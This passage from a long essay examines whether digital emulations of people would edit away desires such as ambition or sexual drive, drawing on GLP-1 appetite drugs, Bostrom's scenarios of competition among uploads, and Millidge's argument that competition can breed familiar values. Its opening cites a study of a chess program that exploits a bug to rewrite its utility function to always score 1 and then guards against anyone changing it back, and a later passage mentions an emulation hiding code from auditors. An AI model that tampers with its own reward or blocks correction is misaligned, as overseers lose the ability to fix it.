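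Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it needs two conditions. The agent has to foresee how the change would affect its later behaviour, and it has to judge the resulting future by its current utility function. An agent with utility function u that meets both conditions would decide whether to switch to another function, v, by comparing how well the future would score on u in each case. A later self that aims at u will normally do better by u, so the agent doesn't switch.

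If the agent instead scores the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, it should switch to one that gives every outcome the top score. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the top score. The program then has no reason to play chess well and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

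The argument for keeping one's goals seems right for many of Marta's values. She would refuse a pill that made her stop caring whether innocent clients went to prison, even if somebody assured her she would feel wonderful afterwards, because she would judge the pill by what she cares about now.

The argument is much weaker for a drive that she disowns. Marta has a collection of drives and values that often conflict, rather than one utility function that ranks everything, and she doesn't consult her envy when she thinks about what sort of life she wants. Deleting it would remove nothing she endorses and would free up her evenings. By Omohundro's own reasoning, an emulation that wanted to protect its real goals should get rid of a drive that keeps interfering with them.

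Omohundro expects a system to work out exactly what its goals are before it modifies itself. That might be the hardest part for a person. When Marta asks herself whether she should be less ambitious, one of her first thoughts is likely to be that her rival wouldn't make the same change. She may not notice that her ambition is influencing her decision about whether to reduce it.

### A contest that both would rather avoid

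A small example shows why that thought about the rival is reasonable. Marta's emulation and the rival's are competing for a prize that each values at 10. If only one strives, the striver wins. If both strive or neither does, they split the prize. Each one that strives loses the equivalent of 4 in effort and sleep.

| | Rival strives | Rival doesn't strive |
|---|---|---|
| Marta strives | 1 each | Marta 6, rival 0 |
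| Marta doesn't strive | Marta 0, rival 6 | 5 each |

Whatever the rival does, Marta gains 5 and loses 4 by striving. The same is true for the rival, so both strive and end up with 1 each. Both would prefer that neither strive, which would give them 5 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If Marta's emulation deletes its wish for the prize, it stops striving and the rival takes everything. The edit was a mistake by its old desires, because it now gets 0 instead of 1, but an improvement by its new ones. Someone who doesn't want the prize would get −4 from the old contest, so 0 is better.

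If both emulations delete the wish, they split the prize without effort. This outcome is worth 5 by their old desires, up from 1, and 0 by their new ones, up from −4, so it is an improvement by either standard. But the 5 assumes that half the prize is still worth having by the old desires. It would be if the prize were processor time that the emulations could use for something else. If the prize is applause, Marta presumably wanted to enjoy it, and applause for a mind that no longer cares might be worth nothing even by her old desires. The edit would then have removed the prize's value along with the effort, leaving both emulations at 0 instead of 1 by their old desires.

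A smaller edit works better. Striving is worthwhile only when half the prize is worth more than 4, so each emulation could lower the value it puts on the prize from 10 to 7 and lose interest in fighting. Each would still enjoy its half, now worth 3.5 to it. This 30 per cent cut in ambition provides most of the benefit here, while removing ambition completely would also remove that enjoyment.

Both edits still need the other side to cooperate. An emulation that lowers its ambition alone gets 0, so each has a reason to wait for the other. Omohundro mentions an exception to goal preservation that could help, and credits it to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by adding to its goals and showing its opponent the change. Shulman's example is a wish to retaliate, which deters attacks. Marta and her rival could instead each add a dislike, worth 2 points, of being the first to break a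 truce. Breaking it would then bring 6 − 2 = 4, less than the 5 from keeping it, and neither would have to give up any ambition.

The rival would need to see proof of the change. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) suggests that auditing firms could inspect a client directly and certify that it has some attribute, much as lenders now rely more on bank statements than on designer suits. An auditor could read the settings on both panels. But a dishonest emulation might hide a small program that restores its ambition the week after the audit.

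### Should present or later desires judge?

When only one emulation edits itself, whether it did the right thing depends on whether we judge by its old desires or its new ones. Everitt and colleagues show which standard keeps an agent's goals stable, but not which is fair to a person.

The main reason to distrust later desires is that an edit can make the emulation approve of it. If the panel has a slider for contentment, an emulation could make itself approve of anything. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) makes a similar objection to Frankfurt, arguing that satisfaction isn't enough for freedom and that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied.

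Present desires have the opposite weakness. A drive tends to bias people towards keeping it, and someone who has never lived without it may be badly wrong about what that would be like. A smoker who dreads life without cigarettes may be glad, five years after quitting, that others disregarded his objections.

In a reasonable test, Marta's emulation would ask before the edit whether its values, leaving aside the drive in question, favour the change, and ask again after living with the change for a while. The second answer should count for a lot if the edit changed only ambition, but for almost nothing if it also changed the values the emulation uses to answer.

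### Could anyone remove status-seeking?

A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias imagined a more drastic edit, a "statusectomy" that removes the machinery emulations use to judge one another's status. The reader doubted that the idea made sense. No mind has time to study everyone it meets, so any effective planner sorts people into rough categories and acts on those. A category that works much like social status might therefore reappear in any mind that has to get things done among other minds, whatever its goals.

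This seems right about *knowing* who has status. Marta's emulation would soon relearn which partner approves budgets and which expert witness juries believe, because it couldn't run a case otherwise. It might also start seeking status again for practical reasons, such as to get more processor time if senior lawyers receive more of it.

But wanting status for what it brings is different from caring about status itself. After a successful statusectomy, the emulation would want seniority the way Marta wants her parking space near the courthouse. It wouldn't lie awake over March, and it would lose interest in seniority if the firm gave everyone the same processor time.

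Status-seeking may also have no single part that an emulation could remove. Cheng and colleagues' work suggests that dominance and prestige are largely separate, and wanting praise, hating to lose, noticing rank and getting angry at a challenger could all depend on different mechanisms. Some of these probably share mechanisms with other motives, as aggression does with mating in male mice. An emulation that removed its pleasure in praise might still hate losing, which would leave it worse off. One that deleted everything connected with status might no longer care about friends' opinions or about doing a job well. This is guesswork, because nobody has found a human circuit for ambition, but sexual desire looks easier to reduce without affecting other motives.

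Another reader of the blog expected most emulations to remove the desire for at least some kinds of status, arguing that it makes them unhappy on balance. Mahadevan and colleagues found that aspiring to high status did not improve psychological health, which gives this view some support. But the contest described above is an obstacle, because the first emulation to give up the desire would lose to those that kept it.

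### People who can already turn down their hunger

Levine's *Freedom of the Will or Freedom from the Will?* illustrates Frankfurt's view with someone who wants a chocolate chip cookie but wishes he didn't. If he can influence that desire, as millions of people now can with an injection, he has some freedom of the will.

The drugs, which include semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound), imitate a gut hormone called GLP-1 that reduces appetite. They appear to weaken the desire to eat as well as making people feel full. In a pilot study, *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, patients' ratings of their craving for savoury food fell from 6.9 to 4.6 in three months, and of how hard it was to resist hunger between meals from 5.9 to 3.1. These are large changes, though the study had no comparison group.

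Many people have chosen this. *GLP-1 use reaches new high in US* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Gallup poll which found that 11 per cent of American adults were taking the drugs to lose weight, up from 3 per cent in 2024, and that a further 4 per cent had taken them in the past. However, these people wanted to be thinner or healthier, and many might have been just as happy with a drug that removed fat without changing their appetite. Uptake also depends on price. HealthDay's *GLP-1 Use Hits Record High As Medicare Opens Access To Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026) reports that some older Americans can now get the drugs for $50 a month, which could increase use even if nobody's feelings about hunger have changed.

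Patients' feelings about losing their hunger are better evidence. Chong, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications*, interviewed 31 patients at an obesity clinic. Many had lived with constant thoughts about food, which patients call "food noise", and many of them found it liberating when those thoughts suddenly stopped. They sound a lot like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. An online forum user quoted in *A Qualitative Analysis of Patient Experiences Using Semaglutide 2.4 mg* similarly writes that the drug "has given me back the control I needed in my life".

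Some of Chong and colleagues' patients missed the pleasure or comfort of eating, and one compared toast to cardboard. Nausea may explain part of this, since patients without it sometimes enjoyed food more. Several also lost their taste for alcohol, though the drug wasn't prescribed for that. An emulation that turned down one drive might likewise unintentionally weaken another.

Chong and colleagues recruited people whose appetite had caused them serious trouble. People with an ordinary appetite might see much less to gain from losing it.

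### Why people stop taking the drugs

Many patients stop taking GLP-1 drugs, as we would expect if they hated losing their appetite. *Revisiting food addiction in the era of GLP-1–based obesity pharmacotherapy* reports that about 45 per cent of patients with type 2 diabetes and 65 per cent of those without it quit within a year.

Their reasons mostly have nothing to do with missing their hunger. In *Real-world semaglutide in obesity cohort*, 103 of 211 patients stopped within a year. As shares of all 211:

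- 10.9 per cent stopped because they had lost too little weight;
- 10.4 per cent because of side effects, which were mostly nausea and other stomach or gut trouble;
- 7.6 per cent lost contact with the researchers;
- 5.7 per cent stopped because of the cost;
- 5.2 per cent because they had reached the weight they wanted;
- 4.7 per cent because they switched to another treatment;
- 2.8 per cent for personal reasons, and 1.4 per cent for reasons the researchers didn't specify.

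Patients who quit because food had become joyless probably gave personal or unspecified reasons, or lost contact with the clinic. These groups make up just under 12 per cent of the patients, so even if all of them quit because they missed their appetite, seven in eight patients did not. But some patients who were bored with food might have told the clinic about their nausea instead, because it is easier to explain.

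People in trials are less likely to stop because of cost, since volunteers don't usually pay for the drug. *Effectiveness & safety of semaglutide in weight reduction in obese nondiabetic patients* combined four trials and found that 6 per cent of people on semaglutide stopped because of side effects, against 2.9 per cent on placebo. Evidence on why people stop is still poor. *Persistence in GLP-1–Based Therapy Among Adults with Obesity and Type 2 Diabetes* reviewed seven studies, and only two reported patients' own reasons.

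Enthusiasm for semaglutide also fades. *Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in a Remote Weight Management Program* found that 69 per cent of patients on semaglutide reported a positive experience in the first month, but only 39 per cent did in the twelfth. The share reporting a neutral experience rose from 15 to 50 per cent, while negative reports hardly increased. People seem to get used to wanting food less, roughly as we would expect if they had found the drive a nuisance rather than something they valued.

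The drugs wear off, and many patients inject them weekly, which gives them a regular chance to reconsider. For some of Chong and colleagues' long-term patients, hunger also partly returned while they were still on the drug. An emulation's slider would stay where it was, and a mind that had lost its ambition might never feel ambitious enough to move it back up.

### When a drug for something else reduces desire

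Antidepressants are an opposite case, because patients take them to relieve depression and any loss of sexual desire is an unwanted side effect. SSRIs, the most common kind, often reduce desire and make orgasm slower or harder to reach. Some patients ask for a lower dose or switch to a drug such as bupropion, which affects sex less. Some stop treatment, and others accept a weaker sex life because the drug helps them get through the day.

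Their complaints don't clearly show that people value sexual desire for itself. A patient might mind the trouble with orgasm and hardly notice the lost desire, or might mind losing desire only because a partner feels rejected. Depression also reduces desire, so it's hard to tell how much of the loss the drug caused. People who lose their desire and don't care have little reason to mention it to a doctor.

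Some men take SSRIs because they want slower orgasm, and doctors sometimes prescribe the drugs to people distressed by compulsive sexual urges. Like the men who sought castration to lower their desire, these patients show that a minority will accept real drawbacks to weaken a sexual drive. Most people, though, seem to see weakening it as a loss that some other benefit has to justify.

So people tend to welcome losing a drive they were already fighting and resent losing one they were happy with, roughly as Frankfurt's distinction predicts. This suggests that emulations with sliders would differ greatly from one another, and that they would more often turn sexual desire down than turn it off. We can infer less about ambition, because no drug reliably reduces it and nobody knows how many people would take one that did.

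### Purpose when wanting is optional

An emulation that can edit any desire could remove a desire instead of satisfying it. Marta's emulation might need 300 hours to win an appeal but only a second to remove the wish to win, so it is unclear why it would ever do the work.

One answer is the argument for preserving goals. Marta's emulation wants the client to go free, and editing that desire wouldn't free the client. This argument works for goals about other people or the outside world, but less well for a goal such as coming first at chess, which matters mainly because the player cares about it.

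Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world in which machines do every useful task better than people could, and people can also reshape their own minds. Nobody would need to free the client, because a machine would already have done it. Bostrom suggests that people could still adopt artificial purposes, which are goals they take on to have something to pursue, and could even alter themselves to care deeply about them. Golfers already do a mild version of this. They could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept the clubs and bunkers because they want to play the game.

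A critic might find this hollow, since anyone who can install a purpose can remove it when it gets difficult. An emulation could prevent that by locking the slider until the game was over, but then it couldn't change its purpose during the game if it discovered that it had chosen badly.

This is a reason to keep some of the drive for status. A contest is dull unless the players want to win, and they can compete for rank endlessly. Marta's emulation might turn its ambition down for most of the week and back up for Thursday's chess, where losing has no consequences beyond the game.

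### A trusted copy and a community that resets itself

Some edits will go wrong. Bostrom's 2004 paper proposes "safety pacts", in which a person gives trusted agents the power to reverse a self-modification if they believe it has changed the person in a way he or she wouldn't have approved of beforehand. An emulation could give this power to a copy of itself that stays unedited, watches what happens, and undoes the change within an agreed period if it thinks the change was for the worse.

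In effect, the copy keeps Marta's present desires in charge after the edit has changed them, and it knows her better than any doctor could. But a copy that still badly wants to win may be horrified by a version that has stopped caring, even if the calmer version is doing well. Marta might do better to give the copy a written standard, such as whether the edited version still prepares its cases properly and sees its friends.

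A copy that had to decide within three days could easily approve a change that looked very different months later. Healthy men in the hormone experiments took weeks to lose their desire, and some patients on appetite drugs felt their hunger return only after a year or more. The copy would also have to override a mind that might be happy and beg to be left alone. Marta's emulation agreed to this in advance, but the mind that begs has somewhat different desires from the one that agreed.

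Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, describes a gentler approach, in which people send a copy ahead. His example is meditation. A copy could meditate for several years, perhaps running at high speed, and the original would take it up only if the copy liked the results. Marta's emulation could do the same with ambition, and ask both the edited copy and an unedited one what they thought. (It would also have to decide what to do with an edited copy that didn't want to end.)

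Karnofsky also describes a safeguard for whole communities. Whoever sets up a virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state, people included, whenever something specific changed, such as who was in power or which religion was dominant. A community could use this to reset itself if too many members deleted their human motives, or if someone edited themselves to become a tyrant.

Karnofsky finds the idea disturbing, because a ruler could use the same mechanism to stay in office forever. Citizens who started to object would be reset to a state in which they hadn't yet thought of objecting, with no memory of having tried. An owner could do the same to workers who turned their ambition down, or up. People outside could still destroy or hack the server, but he points out that it might be light years from anyone who cared to. He thinks a wise and fair society might use resets well,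 for instance to protect basic rights.

Bostrom's pact is much less dangerous than a communal reset, because the person who will be edited chooses the overseer, and the overseer's power expires. A communal reset has no natural end and applies to people who never agreed to it. It would also undo what people had learned, along with any drift in their values. If Marta's emulation realized, after ten years of thought, that it had been wrong to want so much admiration, a program that only checked how much admiration its citizens wanted would treat the insight as a fault and erase it.

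## Nick Bostrom's scenarios of competition among uploads

Marta's emulation could lock every slider on its control panel and keep all of her desires for good, but minds like it might still become very rare if emulations that cared less about sex and winning multiplied faster. Bostrom examines this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he argues against the belief that evolution, having produced brains, language and science, will go on producing things worth having. He describes two bleak futures that uncontrolled competition could lead to, though he thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that it would or that it wouldn't.

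### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

In one of these futures, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its skill with numbers or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so uploads face pressure to standardize. An uploaded lawyer might rent a module for legal research, then one for cross-examination, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and makes its decisions. An upload that insisted on questioning witnesses itself would slowly lose business to those that rented the module. The scenario ends with a rich, intelligent society in which nothing is conscious, so nobody enjoys the wealth.

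All this requires modules from different minds to fit together, and Bostrom accepts that they might not. The most efficient bundle of abilities could be about the size of a human mind. Research on worms gives this doubt some support. Neuropeptides connect many neurons that share no synapse, so a part of a brain that relies on these signals would be hard to cut out and sell. But human minds may be the best design only for brains made of cells. Engineers who could copy modules at will and link them with very fast connections might find a better one.

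In this future, status-seeking could continue after no one is left to enjoy status. If the executive module had recorded that Marta wants to outrank her rivals, it might keep seeking prestige for her after the last conscious part of her had gone. If a desire is just an internal state that steers choices, the machine would still contain a desire to win. Most people who hope that human values will persist presumably also hope that someone will be conscious to enjoy what they value.

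In the other future, uploads stay conscious but only work. Bostrom thinks much of life's meaning comes from enjoying things for their own sake, and his examples include humour, love, games, sex, dancing, friendship and sport. He doesn't list winning, though it's hard to imagine sport without it. People enjoy the things he lists because doing so helped their ancestors, but it might not help an upload. Uploads might instead do best through endless drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

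### Why leisure could become a handicap

People today don't try very hard to multiply, as low birth rates in rich countries show. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stopped changing, evolution would probably make people try harder over many generations, perhaps by giving them a direct wish for descendants or an instinctive dislike of contraception.

Copying could make a population of uploads outgrow its wealth almost at once. A copy is an adult from the moment it starts running, and Bostrom thinks that the population could double within days. If the economy doubled every year and the number of uploads doubled every week, after ten weeks there would be 1,024 times as many uploads and only about 14 per cent more wealth. The average upload would then have roughly a thousandth of what it had before. A government that guaranteed everyone a minimum income and let everyone copy freely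 would go bankrupt very quickly. The population would keep growing rapidly until a typical upload could barely pay for its hardware.

An upload can then afford very little leisure. If hardware costs $2 an hour and work pays $2.05, an upload that works all the time makes a profit of five cents an hour. An upload that spends a tenth of its time dancing or flirting earns about $1.85 an hour on average and can't pay for its hardware.

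An upload facing competition might flirt less but still want to flirt as much as before. If holding back took no effort, it would do as well as an upload that had never wanted to flirt, and selection would not favor either. But if the desire was even slightly distracting, uploads without it would earn a little more and could afford more copies of themselves.

Competition has changed people's lives against their wishes before. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, though few people would have chosen it. Assadi calls a future that results from competition rather than anyone's choice an "evolutionary future". The example supports only part of the worry about uploads, however,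 because competition changed farmers' daily activities much more than their desires, and they remained interested in sex and rank.

### How a tiny minority of workers could take over

Suppose that pleasure-loving uploads hold 99 per cent of all resources and pure workers hold 1 per cent. The workers reinvest everything, and their resources grow by 12 per cent in each period. The pleasure-loving uploads could grow as fast, but they spend a sixth of their gains on enjoying themselves, so they grow by 10 per cent. After n periods, the ratio of the workers' resources to the others' is

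(1/99) × (1.12/1.10)ⁿ

The ratio reaches 1 when n = ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10), which is about 255.

| Periods | Pleasure-loving uploads' share | Workers' share | Pleasure-loving uploads' resources, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 94% | 6% | about 14,000 times |
| 200 | 73% | 27% | about 190 million times |
| 255 | 50% | 50% | about 36 billion times |
| 510 | 1% | 99% | about 10²¹ times |

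If each period lasted a year, the workers would catch up after 250 years. In an economy that doubled every month, a period of 10 per cent growth would last about four days, so the workers would catch up in about three years.

Nobody in the example gets poorer, but the pleasure-loving uploads' share of the total keeps falling. Bostrom distinguishes this from the more usual evolutionary result, in which the less efficient group loses the resources it already had until it dies out. He thinks a falling share would be a disaster too, because the workers would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives. By period 510 there might be vastly more minds like Marta's than at the start, which could satisfy someone who only wanted such minds to go on existing, but someone who wanted them to fill most of the universe would have lost nearly all of what they hoped for.

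But painless growth can't last. As Bostrom notes, even a civilization expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than uploads can multiply. Once there are no new resources to claim, one group can grow only by getting them from another. Workers might seize them or lobby for favourable laws. Resources could also change hands without any wrongdoing, since a pleasure-loving upload that spends more than it earns has to sell some of its hardware, and the workers have the savings to buy it.

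Bostrom doesn't think that a struggle over resources would necessarily wipe out the pleasure-loving side. Alliances would probably include members of both groups, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Some pleasure-loving uploads could then join the winning side early and be safe afterwards.

The calculation also depends on the workers keeping their advantage for 255 periods. Assadi points out that when technology changes quickly, a practice that helps at one stage may not have time to spread before the next begins. If working without a break became a disadvantage at period 100, the workers would have reached only 6 per cent. But technological progress may eventually slow or stop, which would give selection much more time.

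Growth, however, depends on what uploads do now, not on what they ultimately want. Patient uploads could work as hard as the pure workers until there was nothing left to claim, then start enjoying themselves, with their share of resources and their old desires intact. But this would take extraordinary self-control, and they would live just like the workers in the meantime. Stopping might also never be safe if their neighbours were still working and had weapons.

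### Display when nobody needs a mate

Bostrom considers one reason to hope that enjoyable activities would survive competition. Dancing, poetry and parties may have evolved partly as displays of qualities that others can't easily observe, such as health, wealth or good allies. These displays are hard to fake because they take resources, like the peacock's tail, which only a fit peacock can grow. If uploads also needed to display their qualities, competition might preserve some of these enjoyable activities.

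Bostrom doubts it, partly because many displays evolved to attract mates and uploads would reproduce by copying. At first, Marta's emulation would still want to look good to a lover, just as people who use contraception do. But charming a lover would no longer lead to descendants, so charming emulations would not become more common for that reason.

Emulations that, in Hanson's forecast, let anyone copy and run them as lovers may be an exception. Being attractive would directly get them copied more, but feeling desire themselves would help only if customers could tell it from pretence and cared about the difference.

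Bostrom also thinks that direct audits of minds might replace display. If an auditor certified that Marta's emulation was the third best of 4,000 trial lawyers, clients would know all they needed to, and the emulation would no longer have to impress them with an expensive office.

The certificate might not satisfy the emulation's wish for admiration. If it stayed in a sealed file, the emulation could feel proud, but nobody would admire it for the result. If everyone read the certificate, some of them probably would admire the emulation, and more sincerely than if they had only seen its office. A public audit could therefore be better than display for the lawyer ranked third, but it would be much worse for the lawyer ranked 3,000th, because no suit or office could hide the result.

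Chess is a useful comparison because players already have public ratings, which predict results fairly well. Players still want to win, and many of them care a great deal about the rating itself. A published measure of skill seems to give people something new to compete over. (Chess players get their ratings by playing, though, whereas an upload could get its certificate by sitting still.)

An audit can show an emulation's abilities, as display evolved to do, without removing the desire for display. But selection could later remove that desire. Once clients trust certificates, an emulation that still pays for a grand office gains only the pleasure of having it, and it can afford fewer copies than a rival that doesn't want one. An auditor who can measure legal skill could presumably measure vanity too, and clients who thought vain lawyers were a nuisance could avoid them.

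### The price of a simulated body

A simulated body would also use computing resources. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagined human minds competing with artificial intelligences that had never had bodies. He compared the human minds to somebody plodding along in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Their software would have to turn every piece of data into something a human could see or touch, such as a book or a gold coin, and then turn it back into an idea, which would raise what he called "the cost of doing business".

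Moravec guessed that a human brain would need up to 10¹⁵ bits of storage, and that a body and its surroundings would need a thousand times more. If that's right, an upload that got rid of both could store about a thousand copies of itself in the same space. But the surroundings may account for most of the extra storage, and many uploads could share them. The Oxford roadmap on brain emulation estimates that simulating the body's chemistry would take only modest computing power compared with the brain. An upload that wanted to save money could therefore delete its simulated surroundings and keep its hormones.

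Moravec didn't think that a human mind could do without a body. He noted that people in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after twelve hours. He expected uploads to start by replacing the simulated body with a simpler program that supplied only the details they noticed. Later they might buy better programs to replace their innermost mental processes, until they were no longer human in any sense. The first step would mainly threaten sexual desire, if the simpler program left out sensation from the skin. Ambition would be fairly safe until the uploads began replacing the processes that made them care about winning.

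### What Spiegelman's virus lost

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala combines Bostrom's two futures with Spiegelman's experiment on viral RNA. Sotala lists limits that keep minds recognizably human. For example, people can't merge their minds, rewrite their desires or copy the best workers. Sotala expects that as technology removes each limit, minds that use the new freedom will outcompete those that don't, just as the shortened RNA outcompeted the original.

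Sotala's statement that the RNA shrank to 220 bases probably mixes up two results. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, reported that the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length by the 74th transfer. The Linda Hall Library gives this as a fall from 4,200 bases to about 700. Kacian, Mills and colleagues (1972) reported the 218-base molecule in *A Replicating RNA Molecule Suitable for a Detailed Analysis of Extracellular Evolution*.

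The original RNA came from a virus that infects bacteria. At first, Mills and colleagues waited 20 minutes before moving a small sample to a fresh tube. The sample made up about a twelfth of the new mixture, so the RNA had to multiply about twelvefold each time to keep up its numbers. They gradually shortened the wait to five minutes, which favoured the strands that finished copying first. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the end, it was multiplying 15 times as fast as the original.

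This example shows how quickly selection can remove something useless. But the RNA didn't need instructions for making the enzyme that copies it, because the researchers supplied that enzyme. A virus normally has to carry these instructions. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) started with an RNA that carried them, and put it through 240 rounds of copying in tiny droplets. Some strands lost the instructions and survived by using enzyme that other strands had made. These parasites couldn't take over completely, because they needed the others. The final population had five lineages, of which three could make the enzyme and two couldn't, and the enzyme from one lineage copied all five. Two further runs also ended with several lineages coexisting.

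Selection therefore doesn't always make things simpler. Spiegelman thought that selection could have pushed early molecules "to greater and greater length and complexity", according to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*. To predict what would happen to Marta's ambition, we would need to know whether it's more like the virus's protein coat, which was useless in the tube, or the enzyme, which the RNA needed to multiply. If ambition wins clients, competition might preserve it. Some writers think competition could sustain much of human nature.

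Uploads would also vary for different reasons than RNA does. RNA constantly makes copying errors, but Bostrom expects that uploads could check each copy against the original and make errors extremely rare. Uploads would still come to differ through learning, editing and new combinations of modules. The people who uploaded would also have differed from the start, even if employers had chosen them all for the same qualities.

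The other big difference is that uploads could see what was happening and agree to change it. In the experiment, the researchers decided which strands did well by choosing how long to wait, and a different rule would have produced different RNA. Bostrom proposes changing the rule that determines which uploads do well.

### Taxes, subsidies and a single authority

Bostrom doesn't think that trying to prevent pure workers from appearing would be enough. Some people alive today would surely upload, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Others might become like this later, and preventing that could require a static society in which nobody was allowed to experiment. Even very good prevention would only cause a delay. If the workers in the example began with a millionth of all resources instead of a hundredth, they would catch up after about 767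 periods instead of 255.

So Bostrom suggests that an authority could make the pleasure-loving way of life competitive by taxing outsourcing or joyless work and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. In the example, a tax of one sixth on the workers' gains would cut their growth from 12 to 10 per cent, and their share would stay at 1 per cent forever. He prefers a tax to a ban because modules might be by far the best way to do many jobs, and a tax would let people keep using them where they helped most.

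People who want pleasure-loving minds to exist in the distant future could pay for them voluntarily, but most of these people probably wouldn't. One person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would be tempted to let the others pay.

A tax in one country would not be enough either. If that country's economy grew by 10 per cent and its untaxed neighbour's by 12 per cent, the neighbour would eventually overtake it. The taxed country might foresee this and drop the tax long before then. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone shares and enforces.

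Assadi says any of three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. The first two would probably count as singletons under Bostrom's broad definition, but the third is an alternative to a singleton. If a small country could cheaply hold off a much richer one, its people could grow slowly and enjoy themselves. Their share of the world would shrink, but nobody could take what they had.

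The most serious danger of a singleton, which Bostrom acknowledges, is that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. People would have no other country to escape to and no example of a better life elsewhere. Sotala expects all attempts of this kind to fail. Assadi is less pessimistic but warns that trying to prevent this loss of values might not work and might increase other risks.

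The subsidies would also be hard to design. If the authority paid uploads to go to parties, a pure worker could go for the money and hate it. Uploads that used the fewest resources to attend would multiply faster than those that enjoyed themselves. To prevent this, the authority would need the power to inspect everyone's motives as well as their behaviour, and that power would be useful to a tyrant.

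A governing authority would also have to decide which motives deserved support. Bostrom thinks humour, music and poetry plausibly make life better in themselves, but he is much less sure about expensive fashions and macho posturing. He mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth. An authority that shared his tastes might subsidise sex but leave status-seeking unsubsidised, or even tax it.

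## Beren Millidge's argument that competition can produce familiar values

In Bostrom's two bleak futures, intense competition gradually eliminates human motives. In a December 2025 talk, published the following month, AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that intense competition also produced those motives. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and allies for millions of years, and they evolved to make friends, play and get angry at cheats. If competition always destroyed everything except the urge to multiply, humans with these other motives would not have evolved.

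Millidge discusses societies of many AI systems, perhaps trillions, in which no single system has taken control. Such systems might start without any human motives, so he asks whether competition would create some. Emulations would start with all of them, so the question is whether they would keep them under competition. That condition is easier to meet, because a motive that competition would never create can still last a long time if it puts its owner at only a slight disadvantage.

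### How competition could produce friendship and envy

A great many species of plankton coexist, although they face extremely harsh competition, drift in much the same water and live off the same sunlight. Millidge gives several reasons why one superior species hasn't replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another. Each species also creates openings for others. And when one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

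The same thing could happen to motives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pairs of emulations compete for prizes worth 10. Fighters never back down. Yielders give way to fighters, and two yielders share the prize. When two fighters meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers damage worth 16, so each gets (10 − 16)/2 = −3 on average. If fighters are rare, a fighter averages nearly 10 and a yielder about 5, so fighters multiply. If almost everyone fights, a fighter averages about −3 and a yielder about 0, so yielders multiply. The two types do equally well when five in eight emulations are fighters, and neither takes over.

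In the earlier calculation, the pure workers' advantage never shrank. Whether an advantage shrinks as more emulations share it may depend on the motive. An emulation that never flirts saves the same amount of computing time however many others have stopped flirting, but a taste for fighting is most useful when few others have it.

Millidge also thinks that competition leads to cooperation, because a group that works together usually beats the same number of individuals acting alone. The group needs a way to stop its members from cheating. He argues that several familiar drives help with this or with other problems that any competitor faces. Affection leads animals to help those who help them, and play and curiosity lead them to find better ways of doing things. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Many other mammals have similar drives,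 and human societies have added ideals such as honour and justice, which they teach to their children. Agents that need allies and can be cheated might develop similar drives and ideals, whether they are biological or digital.

### Would emulations meet the conditions?

Millidge expects competition to produce familiar values only if the competitors have roughly equal power, gain from trade, and need to prevent cheating. They must also remember each other, have reputations, and be able to communicate, but lack the computing power to work out the best move every time.

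Equal power matters because a dictator doesn't need friends. A single copy of Marta would be no match for an emulation that ran a thousand times as fast or had a million copies. But Millidge points out that an agent can be stronger than any other without being stronger than all the others combined. Suppose there are a thousand clans of copies, as in Hanson's forecast, and the largest has 10 per cent of all resources. It would be more than a hundred times as rich as its average rival, but its rivals together would have nine times its resources.

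Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a reason to doubt that such a balance would last. He expects competition to favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Emulations that cared about their own survival would never attack, but a superorganism might, because it could soon replace its dead with copies.

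In *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson separates two arguments. The general one is that evolution leads to superorganisms because shared values make coordination easier. The narrower one is that emulations could form superorganisms especially easily. The narrower argument is more convincing, because copies of one person start out with the same values, whereas evolution has had plenty of time to turn people into a superorganism and hasn't.

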